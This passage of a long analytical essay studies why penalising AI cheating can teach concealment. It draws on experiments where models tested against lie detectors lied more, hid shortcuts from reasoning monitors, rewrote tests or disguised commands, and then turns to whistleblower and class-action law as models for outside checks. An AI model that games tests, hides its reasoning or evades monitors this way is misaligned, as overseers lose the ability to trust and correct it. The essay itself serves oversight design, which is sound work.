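Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to hide anything, and overt cheating is its best choice on every job. Withholding the reward makes honest work the best choice on jobs the agent can do, but makes concealment the best choice on impossible ones.

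The monitor would have to detect more than 90% of concealed cheating to make it worse than giving up. Even that would not end cheating in this example, because overt cheating still pays 0.05 and becomes the better choice once the monitor detects more than 85% of concealed cheating. To end both kinds on impossible jobs, the monitor also has to detect more than 95% of overt cheating.

An agent often cannot tell whether a job is possible. If it puts the chance that a job is impossible at *w*, the expected reward for honest work is 0.8 × (1 − *w*), which is less than the 0.5 for concealed cheating once *w* exceeds 37.5%. Concealment therefore spreads to jobs that the agent could have done honestly but was unsure about.

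The company may not notice when the agent switches from overt to concealed cheating. Suppose 30 jobs in every 100 are impossible and the agent cheats on all of them. The monitor flags 27 when the cheating is overt and 12 when it is all concealed, so flags fall by more than half although the agent cheats as often as before. The switch may also take a long time if concealed cheating is rare at first, and until then the penalty seems to be working.

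### Why a larger fine is a poor remedy

In the economics of law enforcement, a low chance of detection calls for a higher fine. A company can impose one in training by subtracting points for detected cheating as well as withholding the reward. With a fine of *φ*, concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating when

(1 + *φ*)(*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ) > *c*.

A larger fine increases concealment's advantage over overt cheating because overt cheaters are fined more often. In the example, that advantage is 0.45 without a fine and 0.95 with a fine of 1.

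A large enough fine would still work here. Concealed cheating yields 0.5 − 0.4*φ*, which is less than giving up yields when *φ* exceeds 1.25. But to set the fine high enough, the company has to know how often its monitor misses concealed cheating, which it cannot learn from the monitor's flags. If the company considered only overt cheating, it would conclude that a fine of 0.06 was enough, even though concealed cheating would still yield 0.476. In Hochberg's own example, where the monitor detects only 10% of concealed cheating, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

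False alarms raise the required fine because honest agents are sometimes fined too. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest jobs, the fine in the example has to exceed 1.67. If the monitor flags honest jobs as often as concealed cheating, no fine makes concealed cheating worse than giving up.

### Removing the reward, or paying for an admission

The last column of the table shows what happens if cheating earns nothing even when nobody detects it. Concealment then takes extra effort and protects no reward. The company could achieve this for the billing agent by making the test file read-only and scoring the code on tests that the agent never sees. Hochberg recommends such repairs ahead of penalties. But companies can repair only the flaws they know about, so cheating that monitors miss may still earn rewards.

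The company could also keep the penalty and pay the agent for reporting that a job is impossible. In the example, the payment must exceed the 0.5 that concealed cheating earns. An agent might then report difficult jobs as impossible to avoid the work, so the company has to check some reports and pay nothing for false ones. With a payment of 0.6, it should ideally check about 27% of them. The agent then works honestly when it thinks the chance that a job is impossible is below 37.5%, and files a report when it thinks the chance is higher. If the company checks more reports, the agent goes back to concealed cheating on jobs it is moderately unsure about. If the company checks fewer, the agent reports more jobs that it could have done. As with the fine, the company needs to know how often the monitor misses concealed cheating to find the right figure.

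Timing may matter as much as the size of the reward for honest reporting. Hochberg simulated a small neural network that used the same weights for possible and impossible jobs. When the reward and the penalty started together, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, all 50 runs did. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports. Concealed cheating can evidently become established before the network has reported honestly often enough to learn that doing so is rewarded.

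OpenAI's confession training also rewards honesty, but it rewards the model for admitting to cheating afterwards, and the model keeps whatever the cheating earned. Hochberg's reward gives the agent a reason not to cheat in the first place. According to Hochberg, OpenAI has announced a similar approach, in which graders will also give credit to a model that recognises a faulty task, asks what the instructions mean, or stops without causing harm.

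A clear instruction can sometimes produce honesty without any penalty. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents a specification and a test that contradicted each other. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of episodes overall. After the researchers added one sentence stating which had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. However, a developer cannot foresee every conflict an agent will meet.

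### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with background facts, a question, a true answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, the background says that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

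Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. Undetected lies scored 2, true answers scored 1 and detected lies scored −1. These scores represent reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it. The researchers then trained small Llama models on the resulting preferences, mostly using one with 8 billion parameters.

With reinforcement learning, the results depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. When it caught less than about 75%, the models' rate of deception jumped to more than 85%. One model trained against a detector that caught 57% of lies went on to lie in 93% of its answers, while another trained against a detector that caught 95% lied in 8%.

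A detector that catches 70% of lies fails because some lies are much less likely to trigger it, and reinforcement learning can find those. If it missed lies at random, a lie would score 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 on average, far below the 1 for telling the truth. In that case, lying would score higher than honesty only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. The relevant figure is therefore Hochberg's *d*ₖ, the detection rate for the lies that the model ends up telling, which a test before training does not measure.

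Two changes made models more honest even with weaker detectors. One was a stronger penalty for drifting from an earlier, mostly honest version of the model, which brought deception towards zero with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. The other was training on fixed pairs of answers, so the model could not try out lies of its own. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates.

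These remedies may not work for the most capable models. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. Developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak penalties for drift, and they rely on letting the model experiment. The lies in the experiment were simple contradictions of facts in the conversation, so the 75% threshold may not apply to other kinds of lies.

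### When penalties work

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the role of a monitor's errors directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model on programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests, much like the billing agent. When an ordinary monitor imposed the penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. They then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, which left the model no pattern to exploit. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Heavier use of a real monitor suppressed more cheating but also encouraged more evasion.

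Easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on hard problems and in 60% of runs on easy ones. This fits Hochberg's claim that the temptation to cheat is greatest where honest work is unlikely to succeed.

Other experiments show that penalties can make a model behave better. In *hacktrace* (2026), a model trained without a penalty cheated in 95.9% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, compared with 4.0% when it was trained with a penalty based on a new detector. In a separate comparison over longer training, the new detector reduced cheating to zero, while a rival detector left it at 50.9%. Hochberg also cites an Anthropic experiment in which penalising cheating during training prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour it otherwise led to. The cheating there was easy to detect, so the second condition may well have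 held.

Hochberg's analysis of real training data gives his theory mixed support. He re-examined 266 runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study that penalised coding models when probes classified their activations as deceptive. Of the 119 runs that ended with low deception scores, 75 had produced models whose code passed the visible test much more often than it passed all the tests, so a low score was poor evidence of good behaviour. But heavier penalties went with better behaviour. Gaps of more than 30 percentage points between visible and full test results appeared in 72% of runs without a penalty and 14% of runs with the heaviest penalty.

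None of these studies measured all the costs and detection rates in Hochberg's two conditions, so the conditions remain untested in training real language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may help by introducing a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. For now, the experiments support a narrower conclusion than Baum's. Penalties can produce honesty when the monitor also catches the lies a model would turn to next, but a developer cannot tell from the monitor's flags whether it catches those lies.

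### Google's accidental penalty

The risk of concealment is clearest when the penalty applies to what a model writes about its conduct. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study, OpenAI penalised a coding model during training when a monitor spotted cheating in its written reasoning. According to Hochberg's summary, a little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent.

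Google later did something similar by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for shortcuts that reached a model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

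Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 went unmentioned, compared with 11 before.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them here. The comparison does not establish that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts. The model may not have intended to hide anything, since penalising certain words can train it to stop writing them. The damage to oversight is the same either way, because many monitors depend on that reasoning.

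### Whether later opponents escape the problem

People who favour later opponents can point out that these opponents, such as a customer who finds a wrong bill and sues or a security firm that searches old transcripts, play no part in the agent's training. Their methods vary and may not exist when the agent is trained. If a better model searches 2026 transcripts in 2028, the 2026 model will have had no chance to learn what that search would miss.

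This advantage lasts only as long as the findings stay out of training. Once customers' complaints are used to retrain the agent, customers serve as its monitor, and it can learn to tell the lies they miss. Suppose customers notice 30% of one kind of lie and 2% of another. The company pays damages, collects the complaints and retrains the agent with a penalty for lies like the ones reported. If the agent switches from the first kind to the second, complaints fall by more than nine tenths while the number of lies stays the same.

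The same thing can happen without retraining. If the company tests several versions of an agent with a few customers and releases the one that attracts the fewest complaints, it may choose an honest version or one whose lies are harder to notice. The company gains either way, because it pays damages only for lies that somebody finds.

A model may also anticipate a check it has never faced. OpenAI found that, as training went on, its models reasoned more about how their tasks were graded and overseen. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, agents that wrongly expected an audit of their transcripts disguised some of their commands. Court rulings and research papers describe what past opponents looked for, and they can end up in later models' training data.

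Later findings make the company pay, but they don't change the agent unless the company uses them in training. Penalising the agent for the reported lies may teach it to conceal its lying. The best use of a late finding is to identify and remove whatever rewarded the lie. If a customer proves that the agent doctored its tests, for example, the company should lock the test file and score the agent on hidden tests. Damages can give the company a reason to act, but the court that awards them does not usually decide how the company retrains its model, so the company may not choose the remedy that produces honesty.

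By contrast, an opponent trained alongside the model, as in debate, can learn new ways to find lies as the model changes. But it works only as well as the judge who decides whether it has found one.

### Keeping a second monitor out of training

Hochberg's answer is to keep a second monitor that nobody uses to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Both monitors check the same jobs. If the penalty has made the agent honest, both should flag very few. If the agent now conceals its cheating, the second monitor should flag more, provided that it detects concealed cheating more often than the first. The expected difference is

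(*d*ₖ′ − *d*ₖ) × *κ*,

where *d*ₖ′ is the second monitor's detection rate for concealed cheating and *κ* is the share of jobs that contain it.

In the earlier example, the first monitor flagged 12 jobs in 100 once the cheating was concealed. A second monitor that detects 70% of concealed cheating would flag 21. By Hochberg's approximation, checking about 124 jobs gives an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If only 3 jobs in 100 contain concealed cheating, the company needs to check about 1,240 for the same chance. These figures assume that overt cheating has stopped and that neither monitor raises false alarms.

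The test can miss concealment if whatever gets past the first monitor also gets past the second. Wong and colleagues found that training a model against one AI judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%, and reduced the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. The second monitor should therefore rely on different evidence from the first. If the first reads the agent's reasoning, the second could rerun the original tests.

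The main drawback of keeping a monitor out of training is that the company must leave some known misconduct uncorrected. If the company penalises the agent for doctoring tests after the second monitor catches it, that monitor is no longer independent. According to Hochberg, OpenAI accepts this drawback. It leaves the rewards unchanged for training examples that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalising them might favour concealment. Some of those examples may therefore reward the conduct that the monitors detected. The company can reduce this problem by repairing the faulty task, which removes the reward without teaching the agent what the monitor looks for.

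Holding a monitor back also loses a detector that could have strengthened the penalty. In the example, five monitors that each detect 40% of concealed cheating would together detect 92% if their errors were independent, enough to make concealed cheating a worse choice than giving up. But if all five missed the same fifth of concealed cheating, they could never detect more than 80%, and no number of similar monitors would be enough. Combining monitors makes sense when they use different evidence, though their false alarms also add up. Even then, the company needs a check outside the combination to find out whether the monitors share a blind spot.

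A held-back monitor also becomes a less reliable test the more the company uses it to decide what to release. If the company trains ten versions of the agent and releases the one this monitor flags least, it has selected for whatever the monitor misses, and it needs a fresh test to judge its choice. A company under pressure to release a product will find it hard not to use the monitor this way, which is a good reason to have an outside auditor keep the monitor and run it on the company's logs.

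## What whistleblower lawsuits have found and deterred

Since Congress strengthened the False Claims Act in 1986, whistleblowers have filed more than 18,000 lawsuits alleging fraud against the US government. These lawsuits can help show whether people with a financial stake find fraud that assigned overseers miss, and whether the prospect of being sued prevents it.

### How a suit works

Suppose an employee learns that her company charged a federal agency for "fully tested" billing software, although managers knew that a coding agent had rewritten the tests. She may not represent herself, so she first needs a lawyer, who will often work for a share of the award. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a federal appeals court ruling, sets out what happens next:

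1. She files her complaint under seal and serves it only on the government.
2. The government has 60 days to investigate, and the court can extend this for good cause.
3. The government then intervenes, which gives its lawyers the main responsibility for the case, or declines, which leaves her free to pursue it on the government's behalf.
4. Even after declining, the government can join later for good cause. Once it has joined, it can ask the court to dismiss the case over her objection.

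If the agency lost $2 million, the company owes $6 million in triple damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator is entitled to 15% to 25% if the government intervened and 25% to 30% if it did not (Leder-Luis, 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*). Leaving penalties aside, she would get $900,000 to $1.5 million with intervention and $1.5 million to $1.8 million without it. Few suits reach trial, because defendants tend to settle clear cases and relators often drop those that are going badly.

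### A record year, with much of the money under appeal

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion, the highest total for any year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of this came from qui tam suits. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits, and the government opened 401 cases of its own. In 1987, whistleblowers filed 31 suits and the government opened 340 cases. The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* divide the money as follows.

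| Type of case | Fiscal 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own cases | $1.55 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Qui tam suits in which the government intervened | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Qui tam suits in which the government declined | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |

The 2025 figure for declined suits is misleading because most of it is a $1.6 billion judgment that the government has not yet collected any of. The judgment is against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, for promoting two HIV drugs for unapproved uses, and Janssen has appealed. The jury awarded $120 million in damages, which was tripled to $360 million, and penalties on nearly 160,000 false claims added $1.28 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). CVS Caremark is appealing another judgment, for $290 million.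 Without these two judgments, the figure is less than $400 million.

Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that more than $2.8 billion of the year's total, across all types of case, is under appeal. These appeals also explain why relators, the whistleblowers who bring qui tam suits, received only $330 million. That is about 6% of the qui tam total, compared with an average of about 16% since 1986. Relators get no share of a judgment until the government collects, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* by TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers.

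Suits that the government joins succeed far more often than those it declines. Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, cite a count up to 2009 in which 95% of the 1,134 joined cases ended in a payment to the government, compared with 6% of the 3,920 declined ones. Part of the difference must come from the government choosing the strongest cases, so these figures don't show how much its help improves a suit's chances. But most of the money has come from whistleblowers and officials working together, so the record provides much less evidence of what opponents can achieve alone.

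### Why recoveries do not measure deterrence

A company that settles pays for fraud it has already committed. Total recoveries can rise because whistleblowers catch a larger share of fraud or because there is more fraud to catch. If the threat of suits stopped all fraud, recoveries would fall to zero. To measure deterrence, researchers have to compare what the government spent after a suit with what it would have spent without the suit.

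Leder-Luis shows how far apart the two can be. A relator and her lawyer will sue if

*π* × *s* × *R* > *C*,

where *π* is their chance of winning, *s* the relator's share, *R* the expected recovery and *C* their costs. Suppose a fraud takes $100,000 a month from the government and an employee discovers it after three months. The company would owe $900,000, leaving penalties aside. With an even chance of winning and a 20% share, she and her lawyer can expect $90,000, which may not cover the work. Yet ending the fraud would save the government $6 million over the next five years. If the fraud had instead run for years and was about to end anyway, the suit could pay her very well and prevent nothing.

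### Four groups of suits against Medicare fraud

Leder-Luis estimated deterrence using the payment records of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. Leder-Luis started with 325 Justice Department press releases about whistleblowers and Medicare, grouped the usable ones into 54 kinds of alleged fraud, and chose the four that had settlements above $100 million and were detectable in the payment data. These four cover dozens of lawsuits and hundreds of defendants.

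For each kind of fraud, Leder-Luis built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other spending that had followed the same path before the first suit. The gap between actual spending and this mix after the suit is the estimated saving. Fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, and little other spending matches it at the time, so Leder-Luis also used spending that had risen similarly in other years and shifted it in time to line up. For unnecessary hospital admissions, the comparison was with hospitals in states without such a suit. The estimates cover five years after the first suit, discount later savings by 10% a year, and subtract any extra spending on substitute treatments.

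| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating costs to collect extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Keeping spine patients in hospital unnecessarily | $214 million | $281 million |
| Admitting patients who needed only outpatient care | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
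| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

The total is about ten times the settlements, but 92% of it comes from the first row. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis, plus "outlier" payments for patients who cost far more. Hospitals could qualify for more of these payments by manipulating their reported costs. When a whistleblower sued the hospital company Tenet in November 2002, outlier payments were about $500 million a month, and they then fell by more than half. Leder-Luis's control assumes that they would otherwise have kept rising. But the formula that hospitals exploited applied only before 2004, so a change in Medicare's rules may account for part of the fall. The other three cases together saved about $1.50 for each dollar of settlement.

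In the Botox case, the manufacturer settled claims that it had promoted the drug for headaches. About two months later, regulators approved it for migraine, and spending ended up slightly higher than the control predicted.

Other methods give a wide range of estimates. The suits saved $5.56 billion if spending would otherwise have stayed flat, or $13.7 billion if it would have continued along its earlier trend. A method that removes shocks common to all spending in a given month puts the savings at $27.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate is nearly three times the settlements.

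These savings come from large, successful cases, so they are a poor guide to the average suit. Large settlements usually involve large flows of money, where there is most to save, and the sample leaves out suits that failed. Of the 3,269 completed health suits in Leder-Luis's data, only 35.7% recovered anything. The four groups account for about 7% of the money from health settlements, and their savings can't reliably be scaled up to cover the rest. The estimate also takes the existing system as given, so it doesn't show what officials would have caught without a whistleblower law.

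In other ways the estimate is too low, because it leaves out savings after five years and any other frauds that companies abandoned for fear of a suit. Leder-Luis calls it a lower bound on what the Act has deterred, which is reasonable as long as the remaining suits did not increase spending overall.

The suits also cost the government little. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on health whistleblower suits in 2018, compared with $809 million on Medicare's main programme of audits and reviews. At that rate, ten years of suits would cost about $1.1 billion, well below the lowest estimate of what these four groups saved. The cost estimate excludes the legal bills of relators and defendants, for which no good data exist.

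Evidence from other treatments is mixed. Leder-Luis cites research finding that investigations under the Act reduced unnecessary heart procedures. Nguyen and Perez (2018), in *Privatizing Plaintiffs*, cite a study finding that a whistleblower suit over the drug gabapentin did not reduce prescribing for unapproved uses. Doctors may continue a practice even after the company that encouraged it has paid.

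### Who finds large frauds, and whether money helps

Leder-Luis began with frauds that whistleblowers had exposed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposes fraud in general, using alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. In a 2007 draft, whose figures differ somewhat from the published ones, employees revealed 19% of the 230 cases, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14% and the media 14%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for finding such frauds, revealed 6%.

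In the draft, people with an official role in oversight revealed only about 35% of the frauds, even counting auditors, who had to report fraud they found but did not have to look for it. Their share rose to slightly more than half after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased their duties. NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary of the draft, warns that the increase may have been a temporary effect of the publicity around a few scandals. The sample includes only detected frauds, so it cannot show how many went undetected.

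Employees played a much larger part in exposing fraud in health care, where qui tam rewards are available, than in most other industries. Dyck and colleagues concluded that money encouraged employees to come forward without producing more frivolous suits. This is good evidence that rewards matter, but health care also differs in other ways. For example, each false bill leaves a record that an employee can copy.

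Raising an existing reward may add little. Nguyen and Perez studied Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, which states and the federal government fund together. If each pays half, a whistleblower who gets 20% of the federal recovery receives 10% of the total. Some states passed laws that also gave whistleblowers 20% of the state's half, which doubled the award. Comparing states between 2004 and 2016, they found that stronger incentives did not raise the number of suits or change their quality. The suits took longer, and state fraud agencies brought fewer civil cases of their own.

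Nguyen and Perez think that potential whistleblowers lack the ability to find and pursue fraud, not the motivation. Alternatively, few employees may have known about the new laws, which got little publicity. State agencies may have brought fewer cases because they were relying on whistleblowers or because there was less fraud, and the study's results don't show which. If the agencies were relying on whistleblowers, paying opponents partly replaced the work of assigned overseers, and the opponents added less than the number of qui tam suits suggests.

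### Weak suits and who pays for them

Since about 1995, whistleblowers have won settlements in roughly 75 health cases a year, while filings and dismissals have kept growing, according to Leder-Luis. A dismissed suit may still have had merit, since some whistleblowers run out of money, but officials have to investigate it and the defendant has to respond.

Casey and Niblett argue that the cost of suing helps keep out weak claims. Suppose a whistleblower and her lawyer must spend $200,000 to pursue a case and would share $1 million if they won. They would file a strong claim with a 60% chance of success, which is worth $600,000 to them, but not a weak one with a 5% chance, which is worth $50,000. If they could instead send a tip to an agency at no cost and still qualify for the reward, roughly as under the SEC's whistleblower programme, they would report both. The agency would then have to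 search through many poor tips for the good ones, and might catch less fraud as a result.

Under this argument, a larger reward can reduce deterrence. With a $5 million reward, the weak claim is worth $250,000, so the relator files it. Screening also depends on relators knowing how strong their claims are and caring mainly about money. A relator who wants revenge may sue at a loss. Relators can also avoid much of the cost of suing by letting the government investigate and dropping the case if it declines to intervene.

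AI is now reducing the cost of preparing a suit. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that relators are using AI to search public records for signs of fraud, and that experts worry more companies will face false allegations. According to King & Spalding's *DOJ Announces New Initiative to Prioritize Working with Certain Data Miner Relators*, the Justice Department says that "data miners", its term for relators who search public government data, have filed more than 45% of qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024. Most of these suits are too recent to show whether they are weaker than insiders' suits, but Casey and Niblett's argument implies that people will bring weaker claims as suits become cheaper.

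The government has responded by doing more of the screening itself. In April 2026 the Justice Department offered to prioritize the best data miners and asked them to explain how they validate their findings, according to its *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative*. The government has also encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). A bounty for finding AI lies would attract the same kind of automated search, which strengthens the case for making finders pay costs when their claims fail.

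### Delay and retaliation

Half of the health suits in Leder-Luis's data took more than 964 days, or about 2.6 years. The Janssen case has taken far longer. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions*, two employees sued in 2012 and the government declined to join. The trial came in 2024, and the appeal is still unresolved. An AI company would probably replace its models several times in those years, so a suit over a dishonest model would end too late to correct it.

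Whistleblowers also risk their careers. The False Claims Act prohibits retaliation, and by 2016 Nguyen and Perez counted 31 states with extra remedies for people who lost their jobs or were harassed. These protections have limits. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, which ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and brought a qui tam suit challenging the scientific integrity of the trials. The government first declined to join, then intervened to have the suit dismissed. It argued that her claims had no merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a heavy burden to litigate. In November 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of both the suit and her separate retaliation claim against Ventavia.

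The government's power to end a qui tam suit protects companies from weak claims, but it also means that a relator cannot fully make up for officials' reluctance to pursue a case. If a government depended heavily on an AI company's products, officials might use this power to end a suit against that company.

### Whether qui tam suits are constitutional

Defendants have been trying to end qui tam suits. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer of giving Medicare false diagnoses to obtain higher payments, and the government declined to join her suit. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed it. The judge ruled that anyone who sues for the government acts as a federal officer and must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. No other court had struck down the qui tam provisions.

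On 1 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision. As Morgan Lewis explains, the court held that relators are not officers because they do not hold a continuing position. Their role ends with the case, they receive a single payment if they win, and a second relator cannot take over from the first.

The two objections that the court sent back to the trial judge concern the clauses that give the president executive power and require him to see that the laws are faithfully carried out. The question is whether the president has enough control over private people who sue in the government's name. Three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, but in May 2026 the Court declined to hear a challenge, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments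 Clause*. Janssen raises the same objections in its appeal, which the Third Circuit heard in March 2026 and then sent to mediation. Another case is pending in the Fifth Circuit.

The Fifth Circuit ruled in Jackson ten weeks after Zafirov. The ruling depended on the government's power to dismiss qui tam suits, and Willett wrote that the claims "remain the Government's to control". Supporters of the suits can therefore reply to the remaining objections that a president whose lawyers can end a suit has some control over it. For now the suits continue, and the Justice Department still defends them. A law that let private people sue AI companies on the government's behalf would face the same challenge, and would be more likely to survive it if officials had a similar power to dismiss suits.

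### What insiders know

Most of the relators in these cases had inside knowledge. Nguyen and Perez cite a study of health cases resolved between 1996 and 2005, which found that the defendant's employees brought 75% of the suits. An employee may have the invoices and emails, and may know who gave the orders. Data miners are outsiders, but they also have detailed evidence, because the government publishes the payment records they search.

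The evidence therefore favours opponents who can see what happened, and there is little evidence on how well other opponents would do. In AI, well-informed opponents could include a developer's employees, contractors who review transcripts, and business customers who keep their own logs of an agent's commands. Someone with a single wrong answer from a chatbot has much less evidence. If Nguyen and Perez are right that relators lack ability more than motivation, giving outsiders access to logs would probably expose more AI lies than raising the reward for finding them.

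Even employees may not know that an AI system has lied, because a coding agent can rewrite a test file without human help. If nobody at the company knew, and the company was not reckless in failing to find out, the False Claims Act would not apply even if the government had paid for the software.

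## What class actions have found and deterred

Lawyers who bring class actions usually start from public signs of harm, such as a stream of complaints or a sudden fall in a company's share price, and work back to what the company did. They seldom start with the invoices and emails that many whistleblowers have. Most people misled by an AI system would be in a similar position. The best evidence on what such outsiders achieve comes from securities fraud, in which a company misleads the people who buy its shares.

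### From a falling share price to a lawsuit

Suppose a software company tells investors that its coding agent passes every test, although managers know that the agent rewrites the tests it cannot pass. The share price rises to $50. A year later a journalist reveals the truth, and the price falls to $40. If investors bought 10 million shares at $50, together they have lost $100 million, which makes a class action worthwhile even if most of them lost only about $1,000.

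Correia and Klausner explain in *Are Securities Class Actions “Supplemental” to SEC Enforcement?* that the investors' lawyer pays all the costs of the case and earns a fee only if the investors recover money. The fee is typically 25% to 30% of the recovery. One investor formally leads the case, but the lawyer controls it.

Whenever a company's share price drops sharply, specialist lawyers almost automatically file suit and search its financial reports for false statements, according to *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023). Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) reports that the typical company sued in the first half of 2026 had lost 23% of its market value when the period of alleged deception ended.

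Investors filed 207 securities class actions in 2025 and 121 in the first half of 2026, 15 of them related to AI. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026) reports settlements of $3.1 billion across 73 cases in 2025 and $2.2 billion across 39 cases in the first half of 2026. The median settlement in 2026 was $20 million, and a 25% fee on that would pay the lawyers about $5 million. A suit over a lie that cost investors $10 million might settle for less than $1 million, and a fee of under $250,000 would not pay for a complicated case. Lawyers therefore have little reason to sue small companies, even for serious lies.

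### Why a weak claim can still settle

To win at trial, investors must prove that the company made a false statement that mattered, that it did so intentionally or with extreme recklessness, and that the statement caused their losses. Few cases reach trial, because both sides usually do better by settling.

A large settlement is poor evidence that a company lied, because both sides can gain by settling a weak claim. Suppose investors claim $600 million but have only a one in ten chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $10 million. The company can expect to lose $70 million by going to trial, including its legal costs. The investors' lawyer, on a 25% fee, can expect to earn $15 million from a trial and spend $10 million on it, leaving $5 million. If they settle for $40 million, the company saves $30 million and the lawyer collects $10 million without paying for a trial.

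The executives accused of lying have their own reasons to settle. A verdict against them could ruin them financially, and the company's insurance does not cover serious misconduct proved at trial. In a settlement, the company and its insurer pay. Hopkins (2012), in *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices*, reports that directors and executives personally contribute about 0.4% of settlement money on average. Gary Winnick, the founder of the telecommunications company Global Crossing, paid $55 million, one of the largest personal contributions ever, but he had made more than $730 million by selling shares before the company collapsed.

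This also weakens the case for class actions as compensation. If the company pays, the money comes from its current shareholders, so one group of investors compensates another. Correia and Klausner conclude that investors as a whole gain only if the guilty executives pay. Compensation would work better for customers misled by an AI system, because a company that refunds wrong bills returns money to people who do not own it.

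Correia and Klausner found that chief executives, finance chiefs and other officers were more likely to lose their jobs after a class action, and that those who left were less likely to find a comparable job at another public company.

### What the 1995 reform screened out

Before 1995, investors could sue with little evidence and hope to find more in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. Congress tried to end this practice with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Investors now have to set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can see any internal documents, so their lawyers have to build the case from public information or from insiders willing to talk.

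The reform seems to have improved the choice of cases. In research that Correia and Klausner review, lawyers became more likely to sue, and judges less likely to dismiss the case, if the company had corrected its past accounts, the SEC was also taking action, or managers had sold shares while the alleged lie was keeping the price up. Before the reform, none of these signs did much to predict which companies lawyers would sue.

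However, the first two signs usually mean somebody else has already found a problem. A rule that favours suits with such evidence will keep out many baseless claims, but also true claims when all the evidence is inside the company. The research does not show how many claims of each kind the rule stopped. Correia and Klausner's comparison suggests that lawyers' financial incentives still distort the choice of targets, though less than legal scholars had feared.

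The total number of filings can be a misleading measure of weak suits. In 2017, suits over company mergers made up 198 of the 412 class actions that Cornerstone Research counted. There were 18 merger suits in 2021 and four in the first half of 2026. Other filings fell only from 214 in 2017 to 201 in 2025, so nearly all of the fall in the total came from merger suits. The count may overstate the fall in merger suits, because it leaves out suits that lawyers bring for a single shareholder.

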